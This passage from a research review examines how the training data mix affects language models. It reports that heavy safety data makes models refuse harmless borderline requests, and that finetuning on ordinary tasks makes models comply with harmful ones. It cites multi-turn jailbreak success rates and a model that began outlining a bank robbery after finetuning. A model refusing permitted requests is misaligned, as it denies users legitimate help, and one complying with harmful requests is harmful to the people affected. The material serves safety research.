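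Dong and colleagues also varied the ratio of specialised to general data while holding the amount of one fixed. The ratio made little difference except for code, and they attribute that exception to code already in the chatbot conversations. When they removed the code and mathematics from those conversations, the conflict seen when training on all the data became milder. Datasets that teach the same skill in different styles may interfere with each other more than unrelated datasets do.

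Brief, Ovadia and colleagues (2024) argued for mixing related tasks in *Mixing It Up*. They finetuned four small models on 55 combinations of nine datasets: seven financial tasks, general instructions and mathematics problems. For the three larger models, the best mixture beat training on the target task alone in all 21 comparisons. For example, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the sentiment of financial tweets from 80% to 91%.

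This comparison favours mixing, because each task's dataset appears in 17 mixtures and Brief and colleagues report whichever scored best on the test questions. Luck could explain some of the smaller gains, but hardly one of 11 points. The largest gain, from 67% to about 95% accuracy on yes-or-no questions about news headlines, is also suspicious because all three models scored exactly 67% after training on headlines alone. They may have learned to give the same answer every time.

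Despite these gains, even the best mixed models scored 7 to 12 points below the original models on the business questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning that was not in the training mixture.

Newer experiments include models already trained to reason. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied SFT to a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, both one task at a time and with all four tasks mixed.

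| Training data | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (two measurements for mathematics) | 82.0–83.1% | 34.9% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| Mathematics only | 84.4% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| Science only | 74.6% | 43.5% | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| Logic only | 78.4% | 36.0% | 35.0% | 14.1% |
| Code only | 79.6% | 38.4% | 31.0% | 15.8% |
| All four mixed | 84.6% | 38.9% | 34.0% | 16.0% |

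Training on science alone lowered the model's logic score by 21 points, yet the model trained on the mixture improved on all four tasks (its gains on mathematics and code are within the margin of error). The formula for a mixture suggests that this is because damage to a task with nonzero weight tends to increase that task's gradient, so training on its own data counteracts the damage more strongly. Single-task experiments can therefore make tasks look less compatible than they are in a mixture.

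Model size seems to matter too. When Zhu and colleagues updated all the parameters instead of a small adapter, the mixed model beat the specialist models on two of six tests at 1.5 billion parameters and on five of six at 7 billion. This result is more favourable to mixing than the one Dong and colleagues obtained with their full datasets.

A very small weight on a task may be enough to keep a model from forgetting it. Dong and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code and then on conversations, after which it scored 32.6% on mathematics. When they added 1/256 of the mathematics and code data to the second stage (508 examples, or 0.6% of that stage), the score was 41.9%, and conversation quality did not suffer. Training on all the data at once gave 47.5% on mathematics but slightly worse conversation.

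Reinforcement learning appears to cause less interference than SFT. In Zhu and colleagues' single-task runs, it raised accuracy on the untrained tasks by 2.3 points on average, while SFT lowered it by 5.1. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's gradients being nearly perpendicular across tasks, with a cosine similarity of about 0.001, compared with 0.1 in SFT. They also prove upper limits on the size of the gradients' inner product, but a large inner product can be positive, which would mean transfer rather than interference. A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning changed the model very little. Its updates were over 200 times smaller than those of SFT because the model was learning from its own answers.

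The choice of tasks still matters in reinforcement learning. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports average scores for models trained on different combinations of mathematics, code and puzzles.

| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles and code | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 |
| All three | 49.8 | 73.6 | 49.7 |

Adding puzzles to mathematics and code raised the mathematics score slightly, but adding mathematics to puzzles and code lowered the puzzle score by more than 5 points. The order of training can also matter. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained on mathematics and then science scored 2.5 points higher on science than one trained on science alone.

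### Why help can run in one direction only

The inner product of two gradients doesn't depend on their order, so if a small step on mathematics lowers the code loss, an equal step on code should lower the mathematics loss by the same amount. Real training runs don't show this symmetry. In Zhu and colleagues' SFT experiment, training on code raised science scores by 3.5 points, but training on science lowered code scores by 4.5.

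The formula describes one small step, but a finetuning run takes hundreds or thousands. Training on science leads to different parameters from training on code, and the gradients at those parameters differ too. Adam also rescales each parameter's update according to its recent gradients, which depend on the task. Finally, equal changes in loss can produce unequal changes in test accuracy.

In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) studied these one-way effects in 751 finetuning runs. To keep the subject matter similar, they had GPT-5-mini write eight types of question and answer from one collection of neuroscience papers. In each run, they trained the model on 6,000 examples, divided equally among the chosen types, and tested it on a type it had not trained on.

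On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, replacing an average type with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine several facts, by 5.3 points. But adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. Such clear reversals occurred in only three of the 28 pairs of types on Qwen3 and four on a Mistral model. In about half the pairs, though, one type's effect on the other differed in size from the reverse effect.

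A single type could undo the benefit of all the others. Training on all seven other types raised multi-hop accuracy only from 20% to 22%. Leaving out critiques of research methods and two other types raised it to 34%. The choice of types in the mixture explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on a given target, while the number of types explained 11%. Choosing the types most similar to the target worked badly, because similar types can still be harmful.

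The pattern was much the same in models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters but did not carry over well to a smaller collection of cancer abstracts, which suggests that interference depends more on the data than on the model. The scores call for some caution because a program marked the open answers by their similarity to GPT-5-mini's. When Siboni and Rostami compared only one-sentence answers, the two largest effects remained, but two others vanished or reversed. Leaving out a type also makes room for more examples of the rest, so its absence may not explain the whole gain. A mixture chosen for one target scored an average of 2.4 points lower on the other tasks than the equal mixture did.

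### How often do gradients conflict?

Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue in *PiKE* that gradients from different tasks rarely conflict in large language models, although much of the work on multitask training assumes that such conflict is the main obstacle. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on six kinds of English text. The cosine similarity between gradients from different languages seldom fell below −0.1, and between gradients from different kinds of English text it was mostly positive.

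Their method, PiKE, therefore doesn't try to remove conflict. It adjusts each task's share of the batch, $w_k$, at regular intervals:

$$w_k\leftarrow w_k\exp\!\left(\zeta_1\lVert g_k\rVert^2-\frac{\zeta_2}{2b}\sigma_k^2\right),$$

and then divides all the shares by their sum. Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the gradient between examples of task k, b is the batch size, and the developer chooses the constants $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$. A task with a large average gradient receives more data, because a step on it should lower the total loss quickly. A task with a noisy gradient receives less. If two tasks have equal shares and the bracket is 0.3 for one and 0 for the other, the shares become 57% and 43%.

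On the six kinds of English text, PiKE reached an average accuracy of 47.6% on four question-answering tests, compared with 46.4% for equal shares. With three languages, it lowered perplexity on English from 11.1 to 9.5 but raised it on German from 9.3 to 13.9. Evidently, performance on a task can get worse without any strong conflict between gradients, because more of the data goes to another task. A variant that gives more weight to tasks with a high loss lowered German perplexity to 9.5 and kept most of the gain on English.

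PiKE's rule of giving more data to tasks with large gradients is also hard to reconcile with the results from reinforcement learning, where Wu and colleagues tried roughly the same thing without success. Large gradients may indicate what remains to be learned more reliably in pretraining than in reinforcement learning.

Low conflict in pretraining may not mean low conflict between safety and helpfulness. In pretraining, every dataset teaches the model to continue text, and German and English documents seldom require different continuations of the same context. Safety and helpfulness data, however, can require opposite responses to very similar prompts, such as questions about killing a process and killing a person. Average conflict over a whole dataset can also be low even when conflict is strong on a few borderline requests. Finally, Li, Deng and colleagues saw gradients become less similar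 as pretraining went on, so conflict may be greater by the time finetuning starts.

*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports conflicting gradients between safety data and users' own tasks when a pretrained model is finetuned on both. Tasks may interfere less in larger models. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) compared the gradient from ordinary text with that from a rare added task. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.10 in a 20-million-parameter model and almost no overlap in a 1-billion-parameter one, but the experiment did not involve two tasks with opposing answers.

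In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced PCGrad, which is designed to remove conflict between task gradients directly. When two task gradients have a negative inner product, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict is most harmful when one gradient is much larger than the other and the loss has high curvature, so that a step overshoots.

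*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) adapts the idea by changing only the user task's gradient, which gives safety priority. For preference optimisation, *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) combines conflicting gradients while following the developer's chosen weights, and reports better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness. But surgery has little to remove when gradients rarely conflict, and PCGrad did about as well as plain mixing in Li, Deng and colleagues' pretraining runs.

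Avoiding gradient conflict may not be enough to preserve safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a safety-trained model that refused every harmful request in the test before finetuning. Attacks succeeded 83% of the time after it was finetuned on 100 randomly chosen harmless examples, and 54% of the time after it was finetuned on the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. If the inner product between the finetuning and safety gradients is small, the next step should do little harm to safety, but the model may still stop refusing after many steps.

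## How much safety data does a model need, and what does too much do?

A few hundred safety examples are often enough to make a model refuse most plainly harmful requests. Larger amounts tend to make it refuse harmless requests too, though how many depends heavily on what the examples contain.

Researchers measure safety by the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, called the attack success rate or the violation rate. Models rarely refuse ordinary requests, so tests of over-refusal use borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but aren't. XSTest, a widely used collection, has 250 of these prompts, including questions about killing weeds or killing time.

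### The first measurements

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. Each safety example paired a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer with a safe reply from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. They finetuned three models of 7 or 13 billion parameters on each mixture for four epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

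With no safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety examples (0.5% of the mixture) made its answers less harmful on average, and adding 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8%) made them substantially less harmful. Even with 2,000 examples, the model showed no real loss of ability on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

But with 2,000 safety examples, 9% of the mixture, the model treated more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts as if they were dangerous. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data held too few harmless prompts of this kind. They also found that the wording of the safety prompts mattered. Models whose safety prompts were questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions more often than models whose safety prompts were instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking in.

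Meta ran a much larger version of the test for *Llama 2* (2023). It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed, added 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples, and finetuned a pretrained model on each mixture for two epochs. It then scored the models' answers with reward models, which are trained on human judgements. The average safety score rose with the amount of safety data, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

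Meta's researchers noticed, though, that the models trained with more safety data answered some questions more cautiously, so they trained a classifier to detect false refusals. On roughly 16,000 ordinary prompts, false refusals rose from one to eight, or from 0.006% to 0.05%. On 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. The problem would have been hard to see from the average over ordinary prompts alone.

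For a single prompt, the change can be abrupt. Meta asked each model for some "spicy" jokes to use at a comedy roast.

| Safety examples | Share of the mixture | Response | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Jokes, with a caution | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 1.1% | Jokes, with a caution | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 25,000 | 2.7% | A refusal, then milder jokes | 0.91 | 0.48 |
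| 50,000 | 5.3% | A refusal and general advice | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 10% | A refusal and general advice | 0.93 | 0.38 |

Quadrupling the safety data from 25,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the safety score here, but the answer became less useful.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta compared mixtures of safety and helpfulness data in models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smaller model needed a larger share of safety data to become about as safe as the larger one. It also had a worse trade-off between violations and false refusals, because the larger model was better at distinguishing harmful prompts from borderline ones. Meta therefore used different safety mixtures for different model sizes.

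Meta also found that the quality of the safety data mattered more than the quantity. Safety training in English did not carry over easily to other languages, some of which needed more examples of their own. Nobody outside Meta can reproduce the measurements, because the test prompts are internal.

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of safety data from 0 to 100% when finetuning a 1-billion-parameter model. False refusals on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 74% at a share of 10%, 84% at 40% and 97% at 100%. The increase agrees with the earlier results, but the levels are hard to trust because a model finetuned without safety data should not refuse 63% of harmless prompts, and the paper defines its measure only loosely.

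### Searching for a balance on a fixed budget

In *MOSAIC*, Dou and Yang (2026) looked for the best way to divide 1 million training tokens among three datasets. The first contained conversations in which a user tries to obtain harmful help over several messages. The second contained borderline but harmless requests, and the third contained instructions with checkable constraints, such as a length limit. They finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, in five rounds, each starting from the original model.

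After each round, they scored the model from 1 to 5 on safety, helpfulness with borderline requests, and instruction following. An automated agent then studied the failures and proposed the next mixture. It could change each dataset's share, the weights of categories within a dataset, and the kinds of failure to focus on.

| Round | Shares: safety / borderline / instructions | Safety | Borderline requests | Instruction following |
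|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | none | 2.76 | 4.67 | 3.43 |
| 0 | 0.50 / 0.30 / 0.20 | 3.23 | 3.64 | 3.53 |
| 1 | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.20 | 3.39 | 3.80 | 3.57 |
| 2 | 0.35 / 0.45 / 0.20 | 4.46 | 4.33 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 0.35 / 0.45 / 0.20 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 0.35 / 0.45 / 0.20 | 4.67 | 4.41 | 3.65 |

Devoting half the budget to safety raised the safety score from 2.76 to 3.23 but cut the score on borderline requests from 4.67 to 3.64. All three later rounds devoted only 35% of the budget to safety and scored higher on both.

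The dataset shares can't fully explain the safety scores, because rounds 2, 3 and 4 had identical shares but scores ranging from 3.97 to 4.67. Moving a tenth of the budget from safety to borderline requests between rounds 0 and 1 changed the safety score by only 0.16.

Dou and Yang attribute the differences between the last three rounds to the weights inside each dataset. In round 3, the agent selected more borderline examples that matched its chosen failure types than in any other round, and all three scores fell. In round 4, it restored some simpler safety conversations, cut back the most extreme category of borderline requests and narrowed its focus. All three scores then recovered.

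This is plausible, but run-to-run noise could also explain much of the spread. Dou and Yang trained one model per round and don't mention repeating any round with the same task weights and a different random seed, which would change the examples drawn and their order. The safety share came to 350,000 tokens, in segments of up to 4,096 tokens, so a round may have included only a few hundred safety segments.

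The choice of test prompts is a less likely cause. The published scores are consistent with tests of 300 prompts, and at that size the choice of prompts should seldom shift the difference between two rounds by more than about 0.25. The gap in safety is much larger, at 0.70. The gaps in the other two scores between rounds 2 and 4 are smaller and may be due to chance. Repeating rounds 3 and 4 with several seeds each would show whether the inner weights caused the improvement.

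Dou and Yang then tested the round 4 model on prompts from other sources. They compared it with the original model and with one finetuned on a random mixture of 1 million tokens.

| Test | Original model | Random mixture | Round 4 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: X-Teaming | 76.0% | 1.0% | 15.0% |
| Attack success: ActorAttack | 51.0% | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| Attack success: Crescendo | 91.0% | 17.0% | 63.0% |
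| Over-refusal: XSTest | 7.2% | 18.0% | 5.2% |
| Over-refusal: OKTest | 4.0% | 26.7% | 5.3% |
| Over-refusal: OR-Bench | 4.7% | 17.7% | 4.3% |
| Over-refusal: PHTest | 11.0% | 36.3% | 9.3% |
| General knowledge: MMLU | 68.5% | 69.2% | 69.3% |
| School mathematics: GSM8K | 81.7% | 78.5% | 81.2% |
| Instruction following: IFEval | 74.7% | 47.3% | 78.2% |

The random mixture made the model refuse between 2.5 and 7 times as many harmless prompts as before, and its IFEval score fell from 74.7% to 47.3%. Dou and Yang don't state the mixture's proportions, but safety conversations made up 79% of the segments in the pool, so safety data may have dominated the mixture.

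The round 4 model is more useful than the random mixture, but it is also easier to attack. Crescendo, an attack that builds up over several messages, succeeded 63% of the time against the round 4 model and 17% of the time against the random mixture. A developer who worried mainly about persistent attackers might reasonably prefer the random mixture. The comparison favours the search, because the search had five attempts and the random mixture had one. Dou and Yang acknowledge that they have not yet compared their agent with stronger baselines, such as a random search over several mixtures.

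### Why refusal spreads to harmless requests

Over-refusal is a form of transfer between prompts. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, consider a model that takes a training step on a harmful prompt x paired with a refusal. Its probability of refusing another prompt x′ then changes roughly as

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse}\mid x')\propto K(x',x),$$

where K measures how similar the gradients of the model's output are for the two prompts. A large K means that the model learns to refuse both, even if only one is harmful.

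Lu and colleagues repeated Bianchi and colleagues' recipe on newer models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 safety examples. K between harmful and borderline prompts was high throughout training, so ordinary SFT did little to separate them. After training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave safe responses to 95% of harmful prompts but refused 34% of XSTest. The smallest model's probability of refusing a normal request, such as describing how a hurricane forms, rose to about 10% partway through training.

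One reason for the similarity is that most of the words in a harmful prompt are harmless. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) use the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless content that a model learns to associate with refusing. To isolate this content, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts, removing only what made them harmful. For example, a request for help stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet became a question about how to retrieve them legally.

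They then finetuned a version of Llama 3 that other developers had stripped of its refusals, weighting the safety loss by α and the loss on harmless examples by 1 − α. The model refused 4% of the rewritten prompts before training and all of them after training with α at 1. Lowering α to 0.2 reduced this over-refusal, but the model still refused 71%. For vaguer versions that had less in common with the harmful originals, it refused 96% with α at 1 and 45% with α at 0.2.

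The responses in safety datasets also contribute to over-refusal, because very varied prompts receive much the same refusal. Liu and colleagues found that between 5% and 15% of the two-word sequences in the responses were distinct in three safety datasets, compared with 21% in general instruction data. They argue that the model memorises the stock phrases and then applies them too readily.

Liu and colleagues also link over-refusal to how the model's internal activations vary from prompt to prompt. An extra loss term based on this idea raised one model's XSTest score from 0.51 to 0.86. But they are inconsistent about whether the term penalises or encourages concentrating that variation in a few directions, so it is unclear why the term worked.

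Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the role of the response more directly. They finetuned base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety responses. The original responses opened with a refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and then gave reasons. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Form of the safety responses | XSTest prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
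|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| Refusal statement only | 48% | 2% |
| Reasons, then refusal statement | 60% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested act | 80% | 5% |
| One of 15 varied refusal statements, then reasons | 55% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 4% |

A model trained only on reasons, without a refusal statement, still declines harmful requests by explaining what is wrong with them. Leaving out the statement almost doubled the share of harmless prompts the model answered, but also led to about four more harmful answers per hundred. On four sets of adversarial prompts, the average rate of harmful answers was about the same with the refusal statement (21%) as without it (20%).

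Varying the refusal statements recovered about half of the lost answers, which supports Liu and colleagues' view that repetition is part of the problem. More surprisingly, the thank-you opening did almost as much damage as a refusal statement, even though it has nothing to do with refusing. Any fixed opening apparently gives the model an easy way to sort prompts into two groups. Once the model has produced the first few words of a safety response, it tends to produce the rest.

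Kim and Kim also found that a model can learn to associate refusal with a single word. They used reasons-only responses but added a refusal statement wherever the prompt contained a chosen word, such as "shoot". This changed only about 51 of the 256 responses, yet the model then answered 72% of harmless prompts about shooting, down from 88%. For each of the five words they tried, the model answered the fewest harmless prompts for that word when it was the chosen one. With 50 test prompts per word, some of the differences were only two or three prompts.

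### What borderline examples can fix

The obvious remedy is to train the model on borderline prompts with helpful answers. Meta did this for Llama 3, writing borderline prompts that closely resembled the harmful ones and using a higher proportion of them in the harder risk areas.

Xue and colleagues measured how much the choice of harmless data matters. They trained one model with about 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca and another with only 248 that they made from the refusal triggers.

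| Harmless training data | Ordinary requests refused (Koala) | Mathematics problems refused (GSM8K) | Borderline prompts refused (OR-Bench, hard) | Harmful prompts answered (SORRY-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before safety training) | 5% | 0% | 17% | 86% |
| 22,000 Alpaca examples | 57% | 96% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 248 matched examples | 21% | 1% | 59% | 8% |

The matched examples did far better with about one ninetieth of the data, but the model still refused many borderline prompts and answered a few more harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues made the examples less similar to the harmful prompts, refusals of ordinary requests rose from 21% to 55% or more.

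The Alpaca result is extreme, since a model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems is close to useless. Bianchi and colleagues saw no comparable effect with a similar amount of Alpaca data. The safety loss probably had a much larger effective weight in Xue and colleagues' runs, so their comparison may exaggerate how much matched examples would help in a more typical mixture. They also detected refusals crudely, by searching for stock phrases.

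Borderline data helped much less in Lu and colleagues' experiments. They added XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, with helpful answers, to their 21,000 training examples. The share of XSTest that the models answered rose from 66% to 74% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 79% to 84% for Llama 3 8B. These gains are small, given that the models had trained on the test prompts. On OR-Bench, a separate set of borderline prompts, the share answered rose from 34% to 53% for Qwen2.5 7B, stayed at 59% for Llama 3 8B and fell from 72% to 69% for the smallest model.

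The two results may differ because the examples differed in how closely they matched the harmful prompts and in how much weight they had. Xue and colleagues derived their examples from the harmful training prompts and used no other harmless data. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the borderline prompts came from an unrelated source and made up 1.2% of the mixture.

Lu and colleagues had more success when they used the same borderline prompts in a separate stage before safety training. This stage trains the model to represent harmful and borderline prompts differently, which lowers K between them. The models then answered 71% to 85% of OR-Bench and remained about as safe. Knowledge declined slightly, with Llama 3's accuracy on one set of science questions falling from 45% to 39%.

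Harmless data also matters for models that reason before they answer. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, finetuned such models on safety data with and without harmless examples. Including the harmless examples greatly reduced over-refusal, which reached as much as 54.7% without them, but raised the attack success rate from 1.3% to 2.0% up to 4.0% to 7.3%. The amount of safety data had no noticeable effect on reasoning ability.

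*FalseReject* (2025) describes a training set of borderline prompts with answers that reason through each request's context. Reasoning models trained only on general data answered most borderline prompts but did badly on safety. Adding the new data made them much safer, and they still answered nearly all the borderline prompts. Well-designed borderline examples can apparently improve safety as well as helpfulness, possibly because the written reasoning teaches the model what would make a similar request harmful.

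### How much the share matters

The same amount of safety data can cause more or less over-refusal depending on its form. Kim and Kim's Llama models, finetuned on the same 256 safety prompts, answered from 39% to 80% of XSTest, and larger safety datasets showed the same trend.

Results from different experiments fit this pattern. The table gives the share of safety examples in each mixture and the share of borderline prompts that the model refused or failed to answer properly.

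| Experiment | Model | Safety share | Borderline prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 5% | 21% |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 5% | 34% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | 9% | Over 50% |
| *Llama 2* | Llama 2 | 10% | 27% |
| Kim and Kim, refusal statement and reasons | Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 61% |
| Kim and Kim, reasons naming the requested act | Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 20% |

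The studies used different methods to detect refusals, and Meta used its own borderline prompts instead of XSTest, so small differences mean little. But the last two rows come from the same experiment and differ by more than any of the others do.

For direct harmful requests, the number of safety examples matters mainly up to the first few hundred or thousand. After that, the form of the responses and the choice of harmless examples affect over-refusal more than the share of safety data does. Borderline examples help most when they closely resemble the harmful training prompts, but they usually reduce safety by a few percentage points.

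Models refuse adversarial prompts less reliably than direct ones. Kim and Kim's models, trained with 256 safety examples, answered 2% to 6% of direct harmful requests but about 20% of adversarial ones. The random mixture in Dou and Yang's test suggests that heavy safety training can block more of the persistent attacks, but only with much more over-refusal. Most of this evidence comes from models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Meta's comparison suggests that larger models need a smaller share of safety data and have a better trade-off between safety and over-refusal.

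## Can finetuning on harmless tasks weaken safety?

Finetuning a safety-trained model on ordinary instructions or code often makes it comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. Finetuning on mathematics problems or medical exam questions usually weakens safety only a little. Many companies finetune released chat models on their own data. Unless they add safety examples, safety has a task weight of zero, so nothing in the data counteracts interference from the other tasks.

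### Early evidence

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, finetuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 for one epoch on popular public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The table gives the share of answers rated 5.

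| Finetuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo: before | GPT-3.5 Turbo: after | Llama 2: before | Llama 2: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Safety fell most consistently for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. For Llama 2, the officially recommended learning rate and batch size generally reduced safety less than a higher learning rate with smaller batches.

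Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Multitask Mayhem*, compared tasks by finetuning three models on 1,000 harmless examples of one task at a time, then testing them on 205 harmful prompts. The prompts asked for text, code, a translation or a classification. The table gives the share of prompts each model answered, averaged over these four kinds.

| Finetuning task | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
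|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 39% | 11% |
| Summarising papers | 36% | 40% | 11% |
| Classifying financial news | 48% | 37% | 16% |
| Translating French | 54% | 48% | 13% |
| Writing code | 71% | 51% | 18% |

Finetuning on code weakened safety the most in all three models, and finetuning on summarising weakened it almost not at all. Testing only harmful text requests would have missed nearly all of this, because no model answered more than 4% of them after any kind of finetuning. But after finetuning on code, Llama answered 90% of harmful code requests, up from 39%, and every harmful translation request, up from 29%.

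The translation and classification results are harder to interpret. Most of those prompts apparently came from collections of hateful or biased statements, and the judge counted any answer as a failure, though translating a hateful sentence is arguably less serious than writing malware. GPT-4o-mini answered 92% of the translation prompts before finetuning. Llama's larger losses may also be partly due to training with batches of 2 examples instead of 16.

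### Newer models

The best current evidence comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They produced 138 finetuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, training on Alpaca, Dolly, Code-Alpaca (instructions to write code), GSM8K (school mathematics) or MedQA (medical exam questions). Each run used 1,600 examples, and most runs trained only an adapter. The researchers repeated every combination of model and dataset with three random seeds and tested each finetuned model on 288 harmful requests.

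The table gives the share of harmful requests that five of the models complied with, as a range over the adapter runs.

| Model | Before finetuning | After Alpaca, Dolly or Code-Alpaca | After GSM8K or MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 22–28% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 10–24% | 1.7–5.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% |

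The original Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. It still refused after training on mathematics, but after training on Alpaca it began to lay out a plan. One likely reason is that Alpaca trains a model to start answering almost any instruction, while a mathematics dataset trains it to answer one recognisable kind of question. But training on GSM8K, a mathematics dataset, raised OLMo 2 13B's compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 points.

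Overall, the general instruction datasets did more damage than code. Across seven of the models, compliance rose by a median of 22 points after finetuning on either Alpaca or Dolly, and 15 points after Code-Alpaca. On Ministral, though, Code-Alpaca did the most damage. Jan and colleagues did not test general instructions, so their ranking doesn't contradict this one.

A single run can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 34%, 47% or 59% of harmful requests after training on the same dataset, depending on the random seed. Updating all the parameters weakened safety more than training an adapter did, raising Llama's compliance range from 34–59% to 54–84%. Cao and colleagues did not test larger models or finetuning with reinforcement learning.

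### What the model loses

A finetuned model might comply with harmful requests more often because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or because it still distinguishes them but refuses less. To find out which, Cao and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the finetuned versions.

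At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose compliance had risen by at least 10 points, compared with 87% in the other models.

So the models apparently still recognise harmful requests but are less likely to refuse them. The evidence is correlational, since a probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. The probes also did worse on requests from sources outside their training data, although the contrast between the two positions remained.

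The result fits the idea that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists this among the proposed explanations for the loss of safety. Others are that safety depends on a small fraction of the parameters, and that finetuning pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

Stopping early offers little protection. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 200 examples and 18 points after 400, compared with 22 by the end.

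### Mixing safety examples back in

The simplest remedy is to give safety a small positive weight. When Qi and colleagues added safety examples to Alpaca, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the worst rating fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. All three shares were still well above the 5.5% measured before finetuning.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, asked which safety examples work best. They finetuned Llama 2 7B for three epochs on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. Their other paper, *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), reports the same experiments and numbers, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

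The experiment compared random selection with a method that uses only refusals of harmful requests, in equal numbers from each category of harm. The harm score in the table runs from 0 to 4. The attack success rates are for adversarial prompts.

| Safety examples | Share of the mixture | Harm score: random | Harm score: varied refusals | Attack success: random | Attack success: varied refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
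| 0 | 0% | 2.37 | 2.37 | about 58% | about 58% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 2.16 | 2.07 | 51% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 1.59 | 39% | 31% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27% | 20% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14% | 12% |
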